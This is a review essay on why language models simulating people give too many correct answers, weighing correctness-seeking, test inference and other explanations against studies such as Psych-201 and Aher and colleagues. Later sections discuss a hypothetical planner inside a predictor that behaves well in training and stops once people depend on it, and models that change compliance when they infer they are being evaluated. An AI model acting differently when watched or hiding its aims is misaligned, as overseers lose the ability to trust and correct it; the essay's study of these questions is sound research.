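# Why language models fail to simulate human errors: the rival explanations and how to test them

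## How simulated people come out too accurate, and what a pure predictor would do

Large language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in text by training on very large collections of it. Researchers in psychology, education and marketing use them as stand-ins for human participants. They describe a person in a prompt, add a question, and treat the model's continuation as that person's answer. This works only if the simulated people make mistakes about as often as real people do, and often they don't. For example, a simulated ten-year-old passes a test that real ten-year-olds partly fail, or a crowd of simulated adults agrees on a figure that few adults know. Both are too-correct simulations, in which the simulated person or population answers correctly more often than the real one does. The standard for comparison is the human error distribution, which is how often people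 in a given group give each answer, right or wrong, to a given question.

### The Wisdom of Crowds experiment

An early and very clear case comes from Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They tried to reproduce the classic finding that the median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth, even when individual guesses vary widely. They used five general-knowledge questions that 52 people had answered in a 2013 study. In case the models had seen that study in training, they also wrote five similar questions, for which they had no human answers. They combined 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. to create 1,500 simulated participants. In the prompt, the named person could not consult any source and was to make a best guess if unsure. The prompt ended with an open bracket, after which the model had to give a whole number.

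The table gives the median answer to each of the five shared questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers) in brackets. Davinci and text-davinci-003 are OpenAI models.

| Question | Correct | 52 people | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
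| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

The human crowd did fairly well on the question about bones and badly on the one about aluminium. The crowd simulated by text-davinci-003 had an exactly correct median and an interquartile range of zero on all ten questions, including the melting point of gold and the number of chromosomes in a dog. So did the crowd from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's crowd did too, except that it agreed on rounded values for the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues named the effect "hyper-accuracy distortion". They sampled at a temperature of 1, so each answer was a random draw from the model's unaltered probabilities, and the effect did not come from a setting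 that makes a model always choose its top answer.

They also asked GPT-4 for a short story about Alice, a five-year-old who thinks about travelling to the moon, including her estimates of the distance and the travel time. In the story, Alice has overheard that the moon is about 238,900 miles away. Using her fingers and toes, she divides this by a car's speed of 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours, which she converts to 166 days. Both results are correct to the nearest whole number.

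The paper's three other experiments, on unfair offers of money, confusing sentences and obedience to authority, produced nothing as strange, and in them the largest model gave the most human-like results. This contrast suggests that the problem arises when a question has a correct answer on record, but the comparison is imperfect because Aher and colleagues ran the three newest models only on the general-knowledge questions.

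They guessed that the cause was "alignment" training, the later training that makes a model more helpful and truthful. The main series of models could not test this, because size, release date and amount of alignment training all increased together. So they added davinci, the largest GPT-3 model without such training. Davinci was a base model, and base models "are not trained with instruction following", according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* model page. Its median was wrong on all ten questions, and its answers varied widely. Text-davinci-001, an instruction-trained model of the same generation, had the exact median on six of the ten, with an interquartile range of zero on four. This is the closest the paper comes to a fair comparison, and it supports the guess, but it covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI had not published how they differed.

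Later training alone is not enough to make simulated people too accurate, either. The model must also have learned the fact before it can attribute it to everybody. Text-babbage-001, a small instruction-trained model, gave a median of 1 metre per second for the speed of light. Simulated people can also agree on a wrong answer. Those simulated by text-davinci-002 gave a median of 38 chromosomes for the dog, with an interquartile range of zero, when the right number is 78.

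For the base model davinci, the interquartile range of answers for the speed of light was 299,792,159, exactly 299 less than the correct value of 299,792,458. The lower quartile was therefore probably 299 and the upper quartile the correct value. If so, some of davinci's simulated people gave the speed of light to the last digit, while others were off by a factor of about a million. That mix is closer to what a predictor of people should produce, although the experiment doesn't show that davinci had the proportions right.

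### What newer models do

GPT-4, the newest model in that experiment, dates from March 2023, but newer models show the same distortion. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests from Norwegian primary schools, with almost 72,000 answers from 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6. It simulated half of the classes, giving each simulated pupil the same questions as a real one. The prompt described a typical student of 10 or 11 and added that the student may not always answer correctly. The real pupils got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%. The pupils in the other half of the classes got 66.1%, so the two groups of children differed by less than three points, while the models scored almost thirty points above the pupils they were simulating.

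The distribution of simulated scores was as far off as the average. Balog and Bakken compared each simulated distribution with the real pupils' using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between two halves of the real pupils was 0.006. A program that guessed at random was closer to the real pupils, at 0.518, than any of the six models, which ranged from 0.634 to 0.773.

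Prompting a model to act as a below-average student was unreliable, and one of the two models tested largely ignored the prompt. Taking information away helped. In one version, the model first wrote down at most four facts from the text and then had to answer without the text. This cut the gap in accuracy from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as choosing them sensibly. So the models made mistakes when they lacked the information, but hardly any when they were only given a description of someone who would make them. Even with information removed, their mistakes did not closely match those of real pupils. For Gemini, the difficulty of each question for simulated pupils correlated at only 0.30 with its difficulty for real pupils, compared with 0.90 between the two halves of the real pupils.

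Simulated people can come out too accurate even when the model is given far more detail than "a typical fifth-grader". In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including cognitive tests, and had it answer new questions as that person. Across 19 preregistered studies, the answers of these "digital twins" varied less than those of their human counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes. On questions with an objectively correct answer, the twins "tended to display perfect knowledge".

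*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, uses the term "competence paradox" for this problem in education, where a broadly capable model has to play a learner who knows only part of the material. According to the review of earlier work in *StudentSim* (2026), simulated students differ from real ones in the types of errors they make as well as in how often they solve a problem.

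Studies disagree on whether better models make the problem worse. Balog and Bakken think they do, because the larger model in each commercial pair scored higher and resembled the pupils less. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) found evidence to the contrary in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, a study of 130 conversations between teachers and simulated young learners. Each learner had a written profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. Learners who broke their profiles mostly did so by being too competent. When Xu and colleagues replayed such cases with five model configurations, the more capable models generally broke the profile less often. More reasoning effort did not help, and in longer conversations it was associated with slightly more violations.

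I would not read too much into either trend.

The 130 conversations were selected because each contained at least one violation, so they cannot show how common violations are. The replayed cases were failures of GPT-5.3-chat, which puts that model at a disadvantage against the other models. The tasks also differ, since a written profile spells out which mistakes to make, whereas the Norwegian prompt left the model to work out what a fifth-grader would miss. A stronger model may simply be better at following a profile's instructions.

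### Prediction, conditioning and post-training

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In the first and longest phase of training, it does this on existing documents. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually followed. A model with only this training is called a base model. The same measure, the negative log-likelihood, can also be used to test simulations. The lower it is, the more probability the model gave to people's actual answers.

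This penalty is lowest when a model predicts wrong answers as often as they appear in the text. Suppose that 5 in 100 people answer a question correctly, the other 95 give the same wrong answer, and the training text records all their answers faithfully. A model that puts 5% on the right answer and 95% on the wrong one has an average penalty of 0.20. A model that puts 98% on the right answer and 2% on the wrong one has an average penalty of 3.72. On such text, information about the truth lowers the penalty only so far as people know the truth too. A pure predictor is a model whose outputs are always its best estimates of how the text would continue, whether or not the continuation is true.

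Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Other methods reward correct solutions directly. Neither kind of reward clearly favours accurately reproducing a person's mistake. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training lowers the fit to human answers across several families of models, whereas the davinci comparison covered only one pair.

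The cause matters because some plans for using advanced AI safely rely on prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model as a predictor of what a camera would show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and then training data. Such a predictor predicts what would appear, even if it is false. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, a good predictor forecasts an image of the diamond still in place.

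People steer such a model by conditioning it, that is, by giving it text and letting it predict what would follow. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as inferring which hidden states of the world probably produced the text, then using those to predict what comes next. They hope to condition a powerful model to predict, say, careful human researchers rather than a dangerous AI system that might also have written the text, since the safety of the output depends on which author the model predicts.

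A model that gives the right answer no matter who is supposed to be speaking would undermine this plan. The plan needs the model to output what the described author would be likely to write, but such a model would output what is correct, so the description would no longer control what the author knows. Simulated people who are too accurate could be a sign of this problem. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether models trained on human preferences are best understood as predictors. But a too-correct answer is weaker evidence against that view than it seems, because a perfect predictor can also give too many right answers.

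### One formula for the rival explanations

A prompt seldom settles what kind of document it belongs to. The lines about Ms. Huang and the bones of the human body could come from the raw data of a psychology study, from a quiz with its solutions, or from a textbook. A predictor has to allow for all of these:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(context | prompt) × P(answer | context, prompt)

The sum is over the possible contexts. The first factor is a context's weight, meaning its probability given the prompt. The second factor is how often that answer appears in such a context.

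In an example with invented numbers, a hard question might appear in three contexts, with an answer key that is right 98% of the time, an expert who is right 60% of the time, or a lay person who is right 5% of the time. If the prompt leads the predictor to give these contexts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it gives the right answer with probability 0.49 + 0.18 + 0.01, or 68%. That is far too accurate for a simulation of lay people, but the predictor has made no mistake of prediction. If the prompt makes it nearly certain that a lay person is speaking, with weights of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95, the probability falls to about 9%.

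An ambiguous prompt can explain why a simulated person knows somewhat too much, but near-perfect accuracy requires the predictor to treat the text as almost certainly an answer key. With the same numbers, answering correctly 97% of the time requires at least 97% of the weight on the answer key, even if the rest goes to the expert. If the rest goes to the lay person, the answer key needs almost 99%.

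An interquartile range of zero requires only that the middle half of the answers, ranked by size, all be the same number. A crowd in which 68% are right would produce it, provided that the wrong answers fall about equally above and below. The summary figures from 2023 are therefore compatible with a predictor in real doubt about the context. The Norwegian results are harder to explain this way. If an answer key is always right and real pupils are right 68.7% of the time, a mixture of the two needs about 92% of its weight on the answer key to reach GPT-5.4's score, and about 95% to reach Gemini-3.7-Flash's, even though the prompt described a child who may get things wrong. The sampling doesn't account for the gap either. Balog and Bakken used a temperature of 0.7, which somewhat favours the likelier answers, but on a two-way question it would raise a probability of 69% only to about 76%.

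Peng and colleagues interpret their twins in much the same terms. They treat the answers of the model without any personal information as a prior, or starting distribution, which the personal information should move towards the individual. In their data it moved too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the model without personal information and by 0.252 from those of the actual people. The formula doesn't explain why. The extra text may have failed to shift the weights, or the model may answer much the same in every context.

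Five explanations compete for the too-correct simulation, and each puts the fault in a different place.

| Explanation | What goes wrong in the formula | Still a pure predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-seeking: the model gives the right answer even where its own information makes a wrong one the better prediction | The output no longer follows the sum | No |
| Test inference: the model treats the prompt as an exam or benchmark | Too much weight on contexts with an answer key | Yes, of the wrong document |
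| Open prompt: the text does not fix whose errors to predict | Weight spreads to experts and other well-informed people | Yes |
| Few recorded errors: mistakes seldom survive in text as people made them | The lay person's rate of right answers comes out too high | Yes, of a record that flatters people |
| Memorization: the model repeats an answer or a study result from training | The stored answer dominates in every context | Only a poor one, since it does not model the person |

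Several of these explanations can hold at once, and post-training may work through more than one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower goal, may be a way of conditioning a model, as prompting is. If so, a post-trained model might still be a predictor, with its weights lastingly shifted towards documents in which a careful assistant answers. Post-training might equally have made the model seek correct answers instead of predicting text. The jump in accuracy from davinci to text-davinci-001 fits either account.

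## The view that the model aims at correct answers

Of the five explanations, correctness-seeking differs most from the view that the model is making predictions. Its supporters argue that a model that was simply bad at predicting people should simulate people who know too little about as often as people who know too much. Most studies report simulated people who know too much, so supporters conclude that something in the training must push the answers towards the truth.

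Opponents doubt that anyone has seen a predictor aim at correct answers. A model that only completes text continues a badly written passage with more bad writing. They add that a predictor can be more skilled than the author it predicts. Suppose that in some training documents, the author has put a hash of a passage before the passage itself. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but hard to reverse. A model that reads from left to right sees the hash first, so it can predict the passage only by reversing the hash, which the author never did. If the hash is weak enough, training will probably teach the model to reverse it. The model would then have an ability that the authors in its training data never used, and it could still predict their mistakes. Supporters answer that this is a guess until somebody runs the experiment, for example with hashes of increasing strength.

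The two sides are partly describing different systems. Post-trained models produced the simulated crowds and pupils that were too accurate, while the example of bad writing concerns models that only complete text. The median answer from the base model davinci was wrong on all ten general-knowledge questions, as opponents of this view would expect. The dispute is therefore mostly about what post-training changes, and the claim that it makes models "aim at" correct answers can mean at least three things.

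### A habit, a leak or a goal

The most modest version of this view is that the model has a habit of answering correctly because developers reward right answers during post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reinforces responses that are "helpful, accurate, and thoughtful". Nearly all of this training uses dialogues in which the model answers as an assistant. A question put to a simulated ten-year-old looks much like the questions the model was rewarded for answering correctly, so the habit may carry over.

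A formula shows how strong such a habit could be. One common method rewards good outputs but penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the known solution to this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ base model's probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that 5% of lay people answer a hard question correctly and that the base model predicts exactly this. If the reward for the right answer exceeds the reward for the wrong one by 5β, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 5% to 89%. The base model's estimate of what people say is still a factor in the product, but the reward outweighs it. The formula covers only the prompts on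 which training gave the reward, so it doesn't show whether the same shift appears when the model plays somebody else.

In another version of this view, the Assistant's traits appear in the simulated person. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a language model first learns to simulate the many kinds of characters in its training text. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Taken strictly, the theory gives no reason for a simulated child to know too much, because the knowledge belongs to the Assistant, not the child. But Marks and colleagues also found signs of the Assistant in text that was not the Assistant's.

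Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks for the model. In one example, heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant a request for help with mass poisoning, which it strongly disprefers. The message broke off just before the result. Neither side of the coin was more likely, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. One explanation they consider is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. A simulated pupil might then be too accurate because it has some of the Assistant's knowledge.

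The coin experiment shows that preferences can leak, but it doesn't establish whether knowledge leaks in the same way. Leaks also seem to be the exception. According to Marks and colleagues, post-trained models mostly write like base models outside dialogues. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

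In the strongest version of this view, the model has a goal of being right, and this goal overrides prediction. Such a model would give right answers in every format, even when the prompt makes clear that success means matching people's mistakes, and it would get better at this as it became more capable. The study by Xu and colleagues is weak evidence against this, since the more capable models generally broke their learners' profiles less often. None of the published results requires an overriding goal to explain it.

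| Version | Expected behaviour | Questions without a right answer | Effect on plans that rely on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Too many right answers where the prompt resembles a quiz or a request for help | No change | Forecasts of fallible people are biased, but further training might correct them |
| Leak | Simulated people share the assistant's knowledge, and also its tastes and opinions | Answers drift towards the assistant's own | The described author is never the only source of the text |
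| Goal | Right answers in every format, even where the prompt asks for errors | No change | The description of the author stops controlling what the author knows |

All three versions would cause problems for Hubinger and colleagues' plan to steer a predictor by describing the desired author, but to different degrees. Developers could measure a habit and train against it. A leak is worrying beyond the extra knowledge itself, because other traits could leak too. If the assistant had a harmful disposition, it might also appear in the model's prediction of a careful human researcher. The goal version bears most directly on safety, because the model would be choosing its outputs by a standard other than likelihood.

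A goal of being right differs from the hidden danger people usually fear in predictors. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, a forum essay, separates problems with a simulated character from problems with the simulator that produces it. A simulator may work perfectly and still predict a malicious author. Or it may contain a planner with its own aims, which predicts text accurately during training and stops once people depend on it. Such a planner would have to reproduce human errors faithfully to pass as a good predictor, so overly correct answers are not a sign of one. One commenter on the essay doubted that training would produce such a planner, since a program that just predicts text seems simpler than one that simulates a clever strategist who chooses to predict text.

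### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201 to measure how well language models predict human answers. They issued a public call for data from behavioural experiments, and the resulting collection has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, the material shown and every response.

In an example transcript, a participant sees compound words and presses one key if the word exists in English and another if it doesn't. The participant correctly rejects "descentmajor" and "bunkpunk", but also rejects "seaplane", which is a real word.

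A model reads the transcript from the beginning, and the researchers score it by the average negative log-likelihood of the person's responses. It therefore scores well on "seaplane" only if it gave that mistake a high probability. The model does not have to write anything or play a role, and by the later trials it can base its predictions on many of the person's real answers. For the test, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to 100.

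The study compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with post-trained versions of the same models. It computed Cohen's d for each experiment and averaged the values across experiments. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores.

| Type of post-training | What it teaches | Average loss of fit to human answers (d) |
|---|---|---|
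| Instruction tuning | Following users' requests | 0.11 |
| Reasoning training | Reaching correct answers through written steps | 0.14 |
| Vision training | Processing images as well as text | 0.07 |

The base model did better than its instruction-tuned version in almost every direct comparison. The differences are small by the usual convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small, but they are in the same direction across model families and sizes. An unfamiliar prompt format does not explain them. The main results use plain text without chat formatting, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse with the chat format they were trained on.

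In the Qwen family, instruction-tuned models have fallen further behind their base models at predicting people. The gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, which is evidence against the idea that models must get worse at predicting human errors as they become more capable.

Reasoning training rewards correct answers most directly and lowers the fit to human answers the most, as we would expect if models learn a habit of answering correctly. Vision training also lowers the fit, though learning to process images has no obvious connection with answering correctly. The vision models may also have gone through other post-training, which could explain the drop. The growing gap in the Qwen family is also hard to interpret, because Qwen's developers changed many things between generations. Further training can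 improve the fit, as it did for Centaur, a model trained on human answers, so the drop must depend on what the training rewards.

### More certain, or more correct?

Post-training might only make models more certain, without changing which answer they rate as most likely. Suppose that 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that predicts exactly this has an average log loss of 0.67. A model that gives A 95% has a loss of 1.23, so it fits people worse, even though both models give A the higher probability.

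Binz and colleagues checked this on the part of Psych-201 in which people choose from a fixed set of options. They counted how often a model's most probable answer matched the person's. Extra certainty alone would not change the most probable answer, so this count should have stayed the same or risen. But it was consistently lower for post-trained models, so their most probable answers had changed.

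The check rules out extra certainty as the only cause, but it does not show that the model's new top answers were correct. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the participant, and a model can disagree with a participant by being right or by making a different mistake. To support the view that the model aims at correct answers, a study would have to show that, on tasks with a right answer, the lost probability moved to that answer.

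The pattern across fields makes this gap more serious. Post-training lowered the fit in every field, but most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human rules of thumb and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. This is almost the same as the habit version. For psycholinguistics, they suggest instead that base models should do especially well because they are models of human language, and that any later training with another objective moves them away from this.

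A preference for correct answers can explain little of the loss in psycholinguistics. Psych-201 adds sixteen studies in this field to those of its predecessor, Psych-101. Three of them ask for judgments of similarity, and two ask for free word associations, where no reply is a mistake. Others ask how people understand words such as "some" or "or", where the human answers are the only standard. A few tasks do have an accepted answer, including the one with "seaplane", judgments of grammar and questions about a text. Binz and colleagues report averages for whole fields, which do not show whether these few tasks account for the loss. If they do not, something other than a preference for correct answers is at work in one of the two fields where post-training does the most harm.

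### Near-unanimous answers to questions of taste

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found a related effect by accident in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They tested text-davinci-003, the model whose simulated crowd had agreed on the melting point of aluminium. They gave it the questions from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with large human samples, and ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.

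Park and colleagues could not analyse six of the 14 studies as planned, because the model gave the same answer in nearly every run to a question that the analysis needed. People disagree about questions like these. One of the six studies asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and another asks whether to take 50 dollars or a kiss from a favourite film star. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded as if the question had a correct answer. In a follow-up, the model still gave a uniform answer when they changed the demographic details in front of the prompt.

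The name is misleading in at least one case. Asked to place itself politically, the model chose a conservative label in 99.6% of runs, but it chose a liberal label in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options. A model with a settled idea of the right answer would give the same answer in either order. Most of the other uniform answers did stay the same after the reversal, so they may reflect something more stable, such as the assistant's opinions. Unlike the habit and goal versions, the leak version predicts that answers to questions of taste will drift toward those opinions.

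Park's result also suggests another explanation for why simulated people are too correct. If post-training tends to concentrate probability on a single answer, simulated people will agree whatever the question is. On a factual question, they will often agree on the true answer because it was already the most likely one before post-training. Davinci's median for the number of bones in the body was 136, but 206 could still have been its most frequent answer. The simulated crowd that agreed on 38 chromosomes for the dog would be a case where the most likely answer was wrong.

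The same reasoning applies to the Norwegian pupils. They got 68.7% of their answers right, so the right answer was probably also the most popular one on most questions. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score far above the pupils, even with no preference for the truth. Questions that most people get wrong are more informative. On those, simulated people would agree on the error if the model concentrated on the most likely human answer, but on the truth if it aimed to be correct.

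### Tasks with a recommended answer

Shapira and colleagues reasoned that post-training on human approval teaches models how people ought to behave, so it should improve their predictions of human decisions where people do behave that way and worsen them elsewhere. They compared 120 base models with post-trained counterparts from the same developers, using 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining over a sum of money. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each possible decision, without having it play.

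| Setting | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Games of several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also appears within a single kind of game. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted people better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. From the second round on, when people could respond to what the other side had done, base models won by 82 to 4. Across bargaining and negotiation, base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons when both kinds of model were told to predict what a human would do.

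For the games played once, Shapira and colleagues compared the predictions with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, the predictions of post-trained models at 0.41 on average, and those of base models at 0.28. Post-training had moved the predictions towards the equilibrium, which in these games also brought them closer to human choices. General damage to the model would not improve its predictions in any type of game, so this reversal is better evidence of a pull towards recommended answers than an overall loss of fit would be.

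Shapira and colleagues use "normative" both for the equilibrium and for conduct that people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, so it is less clear which of these the models' choices shift toward. The two can conflict. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each player does better by betraying the other, so the equilibrium is mutual betrayal, but most people would approve of cooperation. Shapira and colleagues measured closeness to the equilibrium only for games played once. For longer games, they infer from the training method that post-training suppresses retaliation and bluffing.

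The gains also seem to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training lowered the fit in every field, including economic games. Both studies draw on the same collection of games played once, but their results may differ because they used different measures. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which is high when a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. A model that assigns 99% to an option that 70% of people choose can still do well on correlation, but the negative log-likelihood penalizes that certainty heavily. Post-trained models could therefore be better at ranking such games and worse at predicting how divided people are.

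*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating correctness, because it separates questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. The belief questions test errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Most of these questions have a right answer, given by probability theory. The preference questions don't, although economists do have a standard for whether answers are consistent. One preference question has two halves. In the first, a person receives 1,000 dollars and chooses between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In the second, the person receives 2,000 dollars and chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both halves, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the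 second.

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models ten belief questions and six preference questions, 100 times each. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the most common human error) or neither. The table shows how often a given kind of answer was the majority for the four largest recent models they tested.

| Model | Belief questions answered rationally, out of 10 | Preference questions answered like people, out of 6 |
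|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to the belief questions and fewer rational answers to the preference questions. This fits correctness-seeking better than the loss in psycholinguistics does, because the models differ from human behaviour mainly on questions with a correct answer. The evidence from the preference questions is weaker, because the rise in human-like answers with model size was not statistically significant.

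However, the models were answering as themselves, so their rational beliefs are not failures of simulation. The closest thing to a simulation was a prompt that told them to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. It lowered the share of rational answers to preference questions by 3.9% and had no significant effect on beliefs. A model that predicts retail investors well should have reproduced some of their errors about probability. But the prompt was a single sentence and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result only weakly suggests that such errors are harder to restore than human preferences.

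Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more rational beliefs because they have more data and computing power with which to identify statistical facts, and that human feedback makes preferences more human-like. They tested neither conjecture and made no comparison with base models. They do not attribute the rational beliefs to a reward for correctness, and another of their results suggests limited ability more than an aim to be correct. When models forecast a series of numbers from a graph, the large ones predicted the next number well, but telling them more about how the series worked made their forecasts more biased.

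### Syllogisms without post-training

If base models can also be more accurate than people, a reward for correctness cannot be the whole cause. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises such as "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". The models had not been fine-tuned to match human preferences. The paper compared their answers with those of 139 people who had chosen a conclusion for each of the 64 possible forms, with "nothing follows" as one of the options.

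On the 27 forms that allow a definite conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The two largest models beat the human average. So even without post-training, a model can give more correct answers than people.

But the size of the advantage depends on how Eisape and colleagues counted answers. They drew 30 answers from a model for each problem and kept the most probable conclusion. Under this rule, even a perfect predictor of people's answers would beat the average person on problems where people's most common conclusion is the right one. They also prompted the models to think step by step, which encourages a worked solution more than an ordinary person's quick reply.

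The correct answer to each of the other 37 forms is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. A model that answered 75% of the 27 forms correctly and none of the 37 would score about 32% overall. People would match that if they answered only 18% of the 37 correctly. Llama 2, another family without such fine-tuning, was about as accurate as people on the 27 forms in a preliminary test.

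The mistakes of the PaLM 2 models also look like those of a predictor. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% of human answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. The models were also very inaccurate on this form, and larger models were somewhat more prone to such fallacies than smaller ones. These models tended to make the same error as people where most people agree on it, and they were more accurate than people on some forms where people do badly but agree less.

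Eisape and colleagues suggest that source code in the training data may have taught the models to reason more effectively. If so, learning to predict text can make a model more logical than the people who wrote the text, without any reward for correct answers.

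## The view that the model takes the prompt for a test

Simulation prompts usually contain a neatly posed question with a blank for the answer, as exams and quizzes do. Supporters of test inference think this resemblance is why simulated answers are correct too often. They may mean either of two different processes, only one of which is compatible with pure prediction.

### An answer key or an examiner

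In the first version, the model infers what kind of document the prompt comes from, which it can do without representing that anyone is testing it. A question about the number of bones in the body looks like a quiz item. The right answer usually follows a quiz item in training text, so a model that only predicts text gives the right answer.

In the second version, a post-trained model recognizes that somebody is evaluating it and shows what it can do. It then answers according to what an examiner would reward, even where other text is more likely to follow, so it is no longer a pure predictor. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) calls this "experiment-awareness" and compares it with a problem in psychology. People who know the purpose of a study may adapt their behaviour to it, so researchers usually keep the purpose from them. The paper cites studies of how well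 models detect evaluations, but none that concern a simulated person who knew more than the real person would.

The second version can explain overly correct answers only if it also assumes that the model thinks its own knowledge is being tested. If the model recognizes that researchers are checking how well it plays a ten-year-old, the competent response is to make a ten-year-old's mistakes.

The purpose that a model infers for a test seems to affect how it responds. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) classified the remarks about being tested that appeared in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on a safety dataset. The model sometimes supposed that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Zhuang and Aranguri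 also inserted such remarks into reasoning that had contained none, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. By the same logic, a model that thinks it is being tested on following instructions should make more mistakes when told to play a fallible child.

### Why a simulation prompt looks like a test

According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), the usual prompt consists of a description of a person or group, a stimulus such as a short scenario, and a questionnaire. People rarely ask questions in this form in ordinary life.

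| Feature | In a simulation prompt | Where similar text occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean question | No typing errors and no reason for asking | Exams and textbooks |
| Fixed answer format | A whole number after an open bracket, or one of four options | Answer sheets and multiple-choice tests |
| Known item | The melting point of aluminium, or a classic experiment | Quiz collections and benchmarks |
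| No stakes | Nothing happens to the person who gets it wrong | Practice questions |
| No surrounding life | A surname or an age, but no place, day or listener | Word problems about invented people |

Several of these features appear in language models' explanations of why a prompt looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use, and why. Rigid formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. For the largest models, with around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons referred to a known benchmark or to the prompt's apparent purpose.

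Removing only the brackets and answer options may not stop a model from taking the prompt for a test. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that models had confidently judged to be evaluations and had another model rewrite them without the telltale wording. On average, this changed the judgment in 48% of cases. However, their models were asked directly about evaluation, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so while playing Ms. Huang.

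### How well models recognize evaluations

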